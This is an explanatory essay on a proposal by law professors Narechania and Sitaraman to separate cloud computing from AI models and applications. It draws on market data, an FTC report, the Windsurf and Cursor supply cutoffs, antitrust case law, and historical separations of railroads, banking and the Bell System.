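# Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal for structural separation in the AI industry

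## The AI supply chain and what the authors propose to separate

Structural separation is a rule that bars a firm in one line of business from operating in another. American lawmakers have applied it to railroads, banks and telephone companies. Two law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, propose to apply it to artificial intelligence. Their main target is cloud computing, the rented computing power that most AI systems run on. Three companies sell about two-thirds of it, and all three also sell AI products that compete with their customers' products.

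Narechania teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, and argued in 2022 that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Sitaraman teaches law at Vanderbilt University and co-wrote a textbook on the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law), the rules that governments have long applied to industries such as railroads and telephones. The two circulated their argument as a draft in 2023, condensed it into a policy brief and presented it to general readers in *Politico* in January 2024. The full version, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), runs to some 75 pages in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, about two of which cover separation.

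### From chip to chatbot

People in the industry call the AI supply chain a "stack" because each layer rests on the one beneath it. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the stack into hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. To show how the layers connect, they use the example of asking ChatGPT for a joke about AI. ChatGPT, the application, passes the request to GPT-4, a model that runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Azure needs processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. The user deals only with OpenAI, but OpenAI's answer depends on Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

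At the bottom of the supply chain, the most important chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 estimates that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the GPU business for AI, and report that TSMC had 58.5 percent of contract chipmaking in 2022, compared with 15.8 percent for second-placed Samsung. They add that a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines needed to print the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each.

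A cloud provider fills warehouses with such hardware and lets customers use it over the internet. The industry distinguishes three types of service, which matter for the legal drafts below. Infrastructure as a service is raw processing, storage and networking. Platform as a service adds programming tools for building and running the customer's own software. Software as a service is a finished program, such as Google Docs. Narechania and Sitaraman give three reasons why few firms survive in this layer. Data centres are very expensive, developers write for the cloud that already has the most users, and customers find it hard to leave. Leaving is hard partly because providers may charge "egress fees" on data that a customer takes elsewhere. Some businesses have said that even a 20 percent discount would not make them switch.

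The combined market share of the three largest cloud providers has barely changed since Narechania and Sitaraman wrote. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google held two-thirds of the market on data from the end of 2023, according to Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). They took 67 percent of spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), in the trade publication CRN. Microsoft had 20 percent, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (2026), which leaves 47 percent for Amazon and Google together. For comparison, Ramzanali puts the three largest American commercial banks at 35 percent of their market, the three largest passenger airlines at 63 percent and the three largest fixed broadband providers at 68 percent.

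The three leading cloud providers do compete with one another for customers. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon lost three percentage points of market share and Google gained three, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). AWS still brought in $46 billion that quarter (Haranas, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, 2026), roughly 27 percent of a $168 billion market. The share left for all other providers has not changed.

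The model layer includes training data, foundation models (large models trained on broad data, which others can adapt or build on) and the means of reaching them. Developers can download an open model, but they reach a closed one through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model on its owner's terms. Narechania and Sitaraman have market shares for chips and cloud, but the model layer is harder to measure, and they rely there on a forecast, which is weaker evidence. They argue that training is so expensive, and good data so hard to get, that in many fields only one or a few foundation models are likely to emerge for each kind of application.

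Their case at this layer is stronger when it rests on who owns the models. Ramzanali lists the ties as of 2025. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had made AWS its primary cloud provider. Alphabet, Google's parent, had its own Gemini models and a 14 percent stake in Anthropic. Several companies were competing to make the best model, but the leading independent developers had taken money from the companies that rented them computing power.

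There are many AI applications, and Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that new ones seem to appear every day. Some, like ChatGPT, belong to the company that made the underlying model. Others come from outside developers, who either pay for access to a closed model or use an open one. Even developers who use open models usually need a cloud provider. A single query costs little to answer, but a small firm has to rent the computing power to answer millions.

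Firms that operate in several of these layers are vertically integrated, and all three leading cloud providers now span the supply chain from chips to applications. Amazon designs its own AI chips, runs AWS, rents out AI models through Bedrock and develops its own model family, Nova, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes in part. It also uses AI in its voice assistant, Alexa. Alphabet designs processors, runs Google Cloud, trains Gemini and builds it into Search and Maps. Microsoft designs Maia chips, runs Azure, has invested in OpenAI and offers the Copilot assistant in Office.

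Model companies have recently begun moving into cloud infrastructure, too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, joined the world's ten largest cloud infrastructure providers for the first time, according to the ranking Haranas reported. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, integration in AI mostly meant cloud companies expanding into models. A rule separating the two layers would now also apply to model companies that enter the cloud business.

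### What the article proposes

Narechania and Sitaraman write that structural separation could be useful at "a number of places" in the AI stack, and they develop one example, in which lawmakers separate the cloud layer from the layers above it. A cloud company would then operate much like an electric utility. It would sell computing capacity as a commodity, for any use, and would own no models or applications to favour over its customers'. They expect this to encourage innovation in two ways. Cloud companies would have to improve their cloud services, since they could no longer grow by integrating upward, and developers could build what they liked without being pushed toward the provider's own products.

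Narechania and Sitaraman borrow structural separation from older law. Their example is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which kept railroads from carrying goods in which they had a stake. They see separation's main advantage as being that a regulator can administer it, because the regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden line of business and doesn't have to monitor how it treats each customer.

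The proposed separation falls between the cloud and the layers above it, so a company such as OpenAI could still own both a model and the chatbot that uses it. Elsewhere in the article, Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a model owner may favour its own applications over those of outside developers. For that problem they suggest a nondiscrimination rule, which lets a firm stay integrated but requires it to treat outside customers as it treats its own businesses.

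Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that government might sensibly decline to separate chips from cloud computing "at this time" and rely on milder rules. They compare three ways the market for AI chips might develop: one dominant supplier, several suppliers with no interests higher up the supply chain, or several suppliers that each belong to a cloud company. They think the second would be the most competitive. But they also recognize that a chip designed for a particular task may work better when the same firm builds the machines around it, and they call the balance uncertain. The cloud companies' engineering arguments for integration are hard to disentangle from their commercial interest in it. In a footnote, they add that if regulators conclude that chips and cloud belong together, regulators can separate the pair, as one block, from models and applications.

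The proposal is legally unfinished, and Narechania and Sitaraman say they do not address the best way to adopt their tools. Some might come through the common law or through agency rulemaking under existing statutes, and Congress could enact any of them. The proposal includes no statutory text, sets no size below which a cloud company would be exempt from the separation rule, and does not explain how existing companies would be split up.

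Narechania and Sitaraman also do not settle whether an investment counts as integration. They describe a properly separated chip industry as one whose producers do not "own, operate, or hold investments in" higher layers. Their passage on cloud is less explicit, although the question matters most there because Amazon's and Microsoft's best-known positions in the model layer were investments in other companies.

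Separation is one of several policies the article discusses. The same part of the article recommends nondiscrimination and open-access rules, sometimes with regulated prices; interoperability rules, such as a common API that would let developers move between clouds without rewriting their software; and public options, meaning a government-run cloud that would sell alongside the private ones. It also has sections on industrial policy and cooperatives. Several of these policies would work together. For example, a cloud company with no models of its own could still turn customers away or charge them unequal prices, so Narechania and Sitaraman want equal-access rules to accompany separation.

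### Later versions

Ramzanali names a range of other people who have discussed or called for separation in cloud computing. They include Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, who listed it as an option in a September 2023 report. Max von Thun and Claire Lavin of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, discussed the divestiture of cloud businesses in May 2025. These writers form a small circle. Narechania and Sitaraman thank West in their article, and Ramzanali thanks both her and Sitaraman in his paper.

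Two later versions are more detailed. A September 2025 paper by Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at Sitaraman's centre, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes a sample bill. On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Broadband Breakfast describes it as a legislative framework, not an introduced bill.

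Ramzanali cites the 2024 article among his sources, but he modelled the separation clause in his bill on the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which Jayapal introduced in 2021, two years before Narechania and Sitaraman's draft. In Swenson's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), Jayapal's office gives national bank charters as the model for separation in her new framework. If these separation proposals share a lineage, the documented part of it starts with Jayapal.

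The drafts divide the stack in different places. Ramzanali puts infrastructure and platform services on one side, because companies sell them together and he thinks splitting them is not feasible today. He puts AI models, AI applications and all software as a service on the other side. Because that last category includes software other than AI, Google could not keep both its cloud and Google Docs. His list of forbidden businesses does not include chips, so Amazon could keep its chip designers with AWS. The authors' footnote would also leave them there.

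Jayapal's framework would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Broadband Breakfast reports that she wants to stop both chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, so Nvidia would presumably face the same choice as Amazon. Her framework also includes restrictions that are not in the 2024 proposal. A chartered company could not operate in social media or search, or own a bank, a retailer or a drug maker, among other businesses. In her 2026 opinion piece for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate*, she writes that she wants to keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses". Separating the cloud alone would not address this concern about the reach of a few large companies across the economy.

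Ramzanali sets no minimum size because, he argues, small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and new entrants should meet the same standards as everyone else. His bill would bind any firm that offers infrastructure or platform services, along with whoever owns or controls that firm. Control starts at 25 percent of the stock, but the bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. A 14 percent stake like Alphabet's in Anthropic could therefore break the rule if it came with either. Companies that build data centres only for their own use are exempt, which Ramzanali concedes leaves some integration, such as Meta's, untouched. Anthropic would have to choose between its models and the services that put it among the ten largest cloud providers if those services met the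 bill's definition of a platform.

The $1 billion threshold in Jayapal's framework determines only who grants a company's charter. Congress charters companies worth that much or more, and a new federal authority charters the rest. The separation rule applies to both groups. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is largely unclear which companies it covers.

Both drafts prohibit common ownership and let the company choose which half to keep. Under Ramzanali's bill, the prohibition would take effect twelve months after enactment. He gives the example of Amazon selling shares in AWS, after which the two companies could not share directors or staff. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal, answering an interviewer at an event in Washington on 1 December 2026, said AWS would have to choose between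 its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and divest one.

Even with that answer, Jayapal's framework does not specify which side of the line Bedrock falls on. Bedrock is the cloud service through which AWS rents out models. Ramzanali's bill would forbid a cloud company from making any AI model available to customers, whoever developed it, so Amazon would have to give up both Bedrock and Nova if it kept its cloud business.

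## Conflicts of interest, self-preferencing and the limits of antitrust law

Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, alongside its own Nova models. It also sells computing power to Anthropic, so it supplies a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such a supplier has a reason to hold its customers back and is able to do so, because it sets the prices they pay, decides who gets new products first and can refuse to deal with them.

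A supplier engages in self-preferencing when it favours its own downstream business over rivals that also depend on it. Narechania and Sitaraman's main example is a company like OpenAI, which lets outside developers build on its models and also makes its own applications. It could charge outsiders more than it charges its own division, give its own applications a better model first, or exclude a competing application altogether. An AI system's answers could also favour its owner's other products. For example, someone who asks Microsoft's Bing what to do this weekend might get a suggestion to play *Call of Duty*, a game that Microsoft owns. Narechania and Sitaraman present all of these as possibilities and do not report that any company has done them.

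Narechania and Sitaraman also cite real conflicts of interest, though most come from outside AI. Several firms have complained that AWS copied their products and sold its own versions, a practice critics call "strip mining". In 2019, AWS released DocumentDB, a database service that Narechania and Sitaraman describe as based on the open-source database MongoDB. Two other cases are closer to AI. Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines that licensed its search data if they used the data to train AI models. Nvidia reportedly preferred not to give large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it.

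Complaints about copying come from companies that lost business, but copying can benefit customers by giving them a second supplier and perhaps a lower price. Narechania and Sitaraman worry more about products that nobody builds. An investor who expects Amazon to copy any successful product will pay less for a stake in a startup, or won't invest at all. Venture capitalists call the area around a dominant company's business the "kill zone", and the article cites a theoretical model of it by the economists Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales. Narechania and Sitaraman add that early acquisitions can also discourage investors, who miss the larger gain they would have made if the startup had kept growing. That effect is uncertain, because many investors back startups precisely because a large company might buy them.

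### When a price squeeze pays

A supplier can also push out a rival that it continues to serve. In a price squeeze, the supplier charges the rival so much for an input, relative to its own retail price, that the rival cannot make a profit.

Suppose a cloud firm spends $50 on the computing power needed to serve one customer and charges rival model companies $80 for the same computing power. Turning it into a finished model service costs any company another $30. The cloud firm sells its own finished service for $100. A rival's cost is $80 + $30 = $110, so it would lose $10 on every customer if it matched that price.

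The squeeze also costs the cloud firm money. Providing its own service costs 50 + 30 = 80, which leaves a profit of 20. If the rival had won the customer, the cloud firm would have made a profit of 30 by selling the rival computing power. It therefore gives up 10 on every customer it takes from the rival, and the squeeze is profitable only if the rival's exit brings larger gains later.

The source of those gains is not obvious. Suppose customers would pay up to 120 for the finished service. With the rival gone, the cloud firm could charge them 120 and earn 40. But it could have earned the same 40 without a squeeze, by charging the rival 90 for computing power and letting it sell at 120. If the rival could do its part of the work for 20 instead of 30, the cloud firm could charge it 100 for computing power and earn 50, so it would be better off keeping the rival in business.

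The "one monopoly profit" objection holds that a firm that controls an essential input can already collect the whole monopoly profit through that input's price, so it gains nothing by taking over the next market as well. On this view, a cloud firm that moves into models probably does so because it can make them better or more cheaply. The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that the firm is free to set the input price and that rivals compete away any profit of their own.

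Narechania and Sitaraman answer the objection in one footnote to a passage about chips and cloud computing. They write that even people who accept the theory might think a firm could extend its power from one layer to another in this industry. They cite the telecommunications scholar Philip Weiser, who argued that a platform owner can sometimes "hold up" applications for extra revenue. Once a developer has spent heavily on a product that runs on one cloud, it can't recover the money by leaving. The cloud firm can then raise its price until the developer barely covers its running costs, and investors who expect this may not fund the product.

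Developers may plausibly fear that a powerful cloud firm will raise prices on locked-in customers, but this is a weak argument for separation because a cloud firm with no models of its own could do the same.

A better answer, which the footnote does not spell out, is that a successful customer may later compete with the cloud firm in cloud computing. In the example, a rival that grew large enough to build its own data centres would stop buying computing power, and the cloud firm would lose its profit of 30 on each sale. The cloud firm could therefore benefit from giving up 10 for a while to keep that rival small.

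A squeeze also depends on the rival being unable to buy computing power elsewhere. The rival in the example could match the price of 100 if another cloud firm sold it computing power for 70, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google do compete for such customers. But switching can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, according to the Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Switching is also harder for developers who use chips designed by Amazon or Google, because each company offers its chips only through its own cloud and developers who leave may have to rewrite their software.

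### What the FTC found

The FTC shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting report draws on internal company documents, so it is better evidence than most of what Narechania and Sitaraman had. But the FTC withheld many names to protect business secrets, so readers often can't tell which company a finding about "at least one" company refers to.

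FTC staff found that the cloud companies learned a great deal about developers they competed with. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to use that output to train its own models. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. One cloud company noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

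The contracts also restricted developers. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. It could not launch a new model on its own service first, or save a much better version for its direct customers. Developers also committed to spend much of their investor's money on that investor's cloud. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon, for example, reportedly required it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years.

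There is less evidence that the partnerships shut out other developers. FTC staff wrote that a cloud company might consider limiting computing power for its partner's rivals, but they reported no case of it. The closest example they gave was a 2023 document in which a cloud company said it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of processing power. Chips were scarce at the time, and another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share. A shortage also harms startups that can't get chips, but it is not a deliberate attempt to exclude them.

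The developers benefited in some respects from the partnerships, which gave them discounts on computing power, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Some of the discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, though FTC staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated similar terms. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

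The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report but disagreed about what it meant. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC press release that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", which goes further than the staff's evidence. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the section on possible future harms. Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025), in *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, point out that both commissioners belonged to the incoming majority.

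### The success of OpenAI and Anthropic

If integrated cloud companies were shutting out independent model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic should have been among the first to suffer, because neither owns one of the three leading clouds and both depend on companies that have their own models. Yet in September 2026, *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, by the market research firm IDC, treated their models as the ones a rival coding model had to match. Anthropic also took money from both Amazon and Google, which suggests that a promising developer can make cloud companies compete for it.

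Investment in AI is also evidence against a kill zone that covers the whole industry. FTC staff noted that investment in generative AI had risen sharply, and Narechania and Sitaraman themselves describe a booming market for applications. Any kill zone is probably limited to products close to those the large companies already sell. It would be hard to measure, because startups that never find an investor leave little trace.

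But OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual customers because their cloud suppliers own stakes in them or share their revenue, and so earn money when they succeed. A cloud company has much less reason to disadvantage a rival that it partly owns. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how a developer without such a backer would fare against a rival that has one. The two companies have nonetheless built leading models without owning a leading cloud, though they may have needed their suppliers' money and computing power.

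### Windsurf and Cursor

The clearest cases of a supplier cutting off a customer come from higher in the stack, between models and applications. In June 2025, Anthropic cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion, and Anthropic had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, that February. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the reported takeover was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply OpenAI and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

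According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf had already complained that Anthropic did not give it direct access to the Claude 4 models on launch day, when the rival tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. Those tools also competed with Claude Code, so protecting Claude Code cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic seems to have been more concerned about OpenAI than about coding tools in general. Windsurf's users could still use at least one Claude model by paying Anthropic for access themselves. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf later fell through, and Google and Cognition, the maker of Devin, divided the company between them, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

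OpenAI made a similar decision the following year. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor in August 2026, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. That month OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the cutoff date and said it would withhold future models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

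IDC thought the decision would help Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It also saw a legitimate worry that SpaceX could train its Grok models on the answers Cursor received from OpenAI's models. The damage to Cursor may be small, since Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of its user traffic.

Both cases show that a developer can lose an important supplier when one of the supplier's competitors buys the developer. They are weaker evidence for the separation that Narechania and Sitaraman propose, because a rule that separated only the cloud from the layers above it would have left Anthropic and OpenAI free to make the same decisions. The cloud may still have played a part in Cursor's case. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it, and IDC suspects that this was partly because Anthropic wanted access to SpaceX's computing power. If so, control of computing power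 helped decide who got a model.

### Why the authors want more than lawsuits

Antitrust law already forbids some ways of excluding rivals. Narechania and Sitaraman think it remains useful, and cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that big cases have deterred other companies from bad behaviour. But they argue that the Supreme Court has made the most relevant claims very hard to win.

Antitrust law does not always prohibit a price squeeze. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for DSL, which carries internet traffic over telephone lines, while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them wholesale service, and so no duty to sell it at a price that left them a profit.

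The cloud firm in the invented example would probably win for the same reason. If it has no duty to supply rivals, it can charge them 80. A predatory pricing claim would require the firm to be selling at a loss, but its retail price of 100 is above its own cost of 80. Even if it did sell at a loss, the rival would have to show that the firm was likely to recover the money later. Whether it could do so is close to the question behind the one-monopoly-profit objection, and the rival would have to answer it in court with evidence about a future market.

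A customer that had lost access altogether might sue under the essential-facilities doctrine. In the article's version of the doctrine, a monopolist must share a facility if competitors cannot reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist has denied them access, and sharing is feasible. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about rivals' access to Verizon's local telephone network, the Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine. It warned that forced sharing can reduce both the monopolist's and the rival's incentive to invest. Narechania and Sitaraman think that parts of the AI stack could qualify as essential facilities. But the cloud would be a difficult case, because three large companies compete there and a plaintiff would first have to show that one of them was a monopolist.

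Narechania and Sitaraman also think that lawsuits are too slow. Enforcers have limited staff, must bring a separate case against each company, and can usually act only after the harm has begun. By then customers may be locked in and competitors gone. Private companies can sue too, but a developer may hesitate to take its own cloud provider to court. They prefer an ex ante rule, meaning one set in advance to prevent the harm, written by legislators or by an agency with technical expertise.

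Investigations of AI partnerships had produced little by the time of the FTC report. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries in 2024 into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and into Microsoft's deal with Inflection, another AI developer. It had closed all three by January 2025. The European Commission was looking into whether its merger rules covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the French authority had begun examining similar investments. In the United States, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the significance of the FTC report uncertain in August 2025 (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

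The government can win an antitrust case and still not get a breakup. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he let Google keep the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, as Digiday reported. He instead imposed six years of rules on its conduct, which a technical committee will help enforce, according to Fortune (2025).

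The advertising case, filed in 2023, was closer to the problem of vertical integration. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied AdX, its advertising exchange, to the software that publishers use to sell advertising space, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Google to avoid breakup in win against DOJ* recounts. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, but on 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected that and every other structural remedy it had proposed, according to PPC Land (2026), and chose rules on conduct instead.

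Her order gave no reasons, and the opinion explaining it was sealed at first, but she had explained her doubts about a breakup during the trial. Digiday reported that she questioned whether AdX had a credible buyer and whether anyone could predict the market three to five years ahead. According to AdExchanger, she also suggested that conduct rules would work sooner than a breakup, which Google could delay for years by appealing.

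Narechania and Sitaraman wrote before either remedy was decided, and the outcomes support their view that courts are unlikely to separate an integrated technology company. The outcomes give less support to the view that dominance in technology is stable enough to regulate in advance. Mehta found that AI was bringing more competition to search, and Brinkema's worry about a fast-changing market would apply equally if Congress separated the cloud from AI models.

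## What separations in railroads, banking and telecommunications show

Congress and federal agencies have separated industries before, so there is a record of how such rules work and how companies have avoided them. Narechania and Sitaraman's law review article uses the Hepburn Act of 1906, which separated railroads from the goods they carried, as a precedent. Their *Politico* article, *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How*, uses the rule that keeps banks out of commercial business. For a fuller history, they cite Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), published two years before she became chair of the FTC.

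Khan found that policymakers often wanted to remove the conflict of interest of a company competing with its own customers. They also wanted to keep essential services stable, limit private power, and have a rule they could enforce. Some separations were total, barring the company from any part in the other business. Others were functional, allowing the company to enter the other business only in a prescribed form, such as a separate affiliate. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal for the cloud would be a total separation.

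### Railroads and coal

By 1900, six companies owned 90 percent of the country's anthracite, a hard coal, and railroads controlled the market. They also carried coal for independent mines, which complained that the railroads would not give them enough cars. Congress had already outlawed this kind of discrimination, but it continued, so in 1906 Congress added a "commodities clause" to the Hepburn Act. From May 1908, a railroad could not carry across state lines any goods it had mined, made or owned, or in which it had any direct or indirect interest. The clause exempted goods the railroad needed for its own operations.

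Lobbying had narrowed the clause before it passed. An early version covered pipelines as well as railroads, but oil and gas companies got pipelines dropped. Several senators won an exception for timber, arguing that railroads built only to haul lumber would otherwise go bankrupt.

The coal railroads felt cheated, because Pennsylvania had encouraged them for half a century to buy coal land. When they did not sell, the federal government sued. In 1905, the defendants' lines carried about four-fifths of all anthracite shipped across state lines, and the defendants or their subsidiaries mined 70 to 75 percent of that coal. The government argued that Congress had meant to separate mining from transport completely, so a railroad could not carry coal from any company in which it owned any stock.

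In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause, including the timber exception, but rejected that reading. It held that only the railroad's interest at the time of transport mattered. A railroad could carry coal it had mined if it had first sold the coal in good faith. It could also carry the coal of a genuine company whose stock it owned, because a shareholder does not legally own the company's goods. The Court took into account that one house of Congress had voted down an amendment that would have covered stock ownership.

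Narechania and Sitaraman write that the act stopped railroads from carrying goods from any company in which they had a stake, but the government argued for that reading in court and lost.

Railroads soon used the ruling's logic. The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western set up a coal company to buy its coal at the mine, before transport began. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against this arrangement in 1915, concluding that the two companies were not trading at arm's length. Khan recounts that the railroad's vice president was also the coal company's president, and that the companies shared directors and an office building. The Court had already ruled in 1911 against a railroad that ran a coal company like one of its own departments, and in 1920 it broke up a railroad and a coal company that shared a holding company. By then any common control was illegal, though a railroad could still own some stock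 in a company whose goods it carried.

Even the stricter version may not have achieved much, since railroads continued to dominate coal. Khan notes that some blamed this partly on J.P. Morgan and other large banks, which found ways to control several of the companies at once.

This history complicates Narechania and Sitaraman's argument that separation is easy to administer. The rule is simple to apply when one company openly runs both businesses, but the courts spent more than a decade deciding when two companies were really one. The same problem would arise with cloud companies' stakes in AI developers, an issue the 2024 article leaves unsettled. A law with the Hepburn Act's wording, read as the Court read it in 1909, would probably not have covered Alphabet's 14 percent stake in Anthropic. Ramzanali's bill, which can also cover small stakes, is much harder to evade.

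### Two separations in banking

People often confuse two banking laws. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 separated banks from commercial companies, such as manufacturers and retailers.

*It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* uses the separation of banking from commerce as a precedent. Almost every business needs credit, much as almost every AI developer needs computing power, and a bank that owned businesses could favour them over other borrowers. This is a closer parallel to AI than Glass-Steagall, which has been compared to Jayapal's framework but mostly separated one kind of finance from another.

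Khan gives the example of a bank that runs a copper business. The bank could refuse to lend to competing copper companies, or charge them more. Members of Congress accepted that many banks would never do this, but doubted that regulators could detect a subtle bias in lending. They also worried that losses in a commercial business could bring down a bank whose deposits the government insured, a risk with no close equivalent in cloud computing.

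The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred any company that controlled two or more banks from buying nonbanking businesses and gave it two years to sell those it had. The Federal Reserve could allow activities closely related to banking, but it rarely did. The act did not cover companies that owned only one bank, and by 1970 the six largest banks had all formed one-bank holding companies to enter commercial business. Congress extended the act to one-bank holding companies that year.

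The separation between banking and commerce survives, but it has gaps. Walmart tried to acquire a federally insured lender in the mid-2000s and gave up in 2007 after unions, business groups and members of Congress objected. But the Federal Reserve began loosening the rules in the late 1990s, and by 2013 the public had learned that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were supplying crude oil, storing aluminium and running power plants. Many of the biggest banks then sold much of this business. The Federal Reserve proposed tighter rules in 2016 but had not completed them when Khan wrote.

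Glass-Steagall eroded more completely. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' sister companies underwrite corporate securities, that is, buy new shares and bonds from companies and resell them to investors. Underwriting was at first limited to 5 percent of a sister company's revenue, but by 1996 the limit was 25 percent. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned an investment bank. Congress repealed the ban on such affiliations in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 but kept the rule that a deposit-taking bank could not itself underwrite company shares, so a nearly total separation became a functional one.

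The original supporters of Glass-Steagall feared that a bank with a struggling borrower would sell the borrower's bonds to the public and use the proceeds to get its own loan repaid. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested this argument in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994) by comparing securities that commercial banks and their affiliates had underwritten before the act with similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks. The commercial banks' securities defaulted less often, although the argument implied that they would default more often. Kroszner and Rajan concluded that investors had understood the conflict of interest, so banks had to offer safer securities to attract buyers.

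Kroszner and Rajan's finding is a good reason not to assume that a conflict of interest causes harm. It applies less to the cloud, because investors who distrusted a bank could buy other bonds, while an AI developer may understand its supplier's conflict of interest and still have few other places to get enough computing power. Kroszner and Rajan also did not study the separation of banking from commerce. Rajan later co-wrote the "kill zone" model that Narechania and Sitaraman cite to support their argument.

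### Three attempts to restrain the Bell System

Until 1984, AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service in the United States. It also sold long-distance calls, made telephone equipment through Western Electric and ran Bell Laboratories. Competitors in long distance and equipment could not reach most customers without Bell's local lines.

The Justice Department sued in 1949, alleging that Western Electric had monopolized telephone equipment. The case ended in a 1956 consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents without royalties and limit its business to telecommunications.

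*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on those Bell patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. Within telecommunications, free patents did not help rivals much because Bell still controlled the network and bought most of its equipment from itself.

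The study suggests that sharing technology is not enough when the owner of a bottleneck also competes with the firms that need it. But it measures the effect of patent licensing, so it can't show that separation would have worked better. The gains outside telecommunications are also hard to attribute to licensing alone. The decree kept Bell out of those markets, so companies there could build on its patents without worrying that Bell would compete with them.

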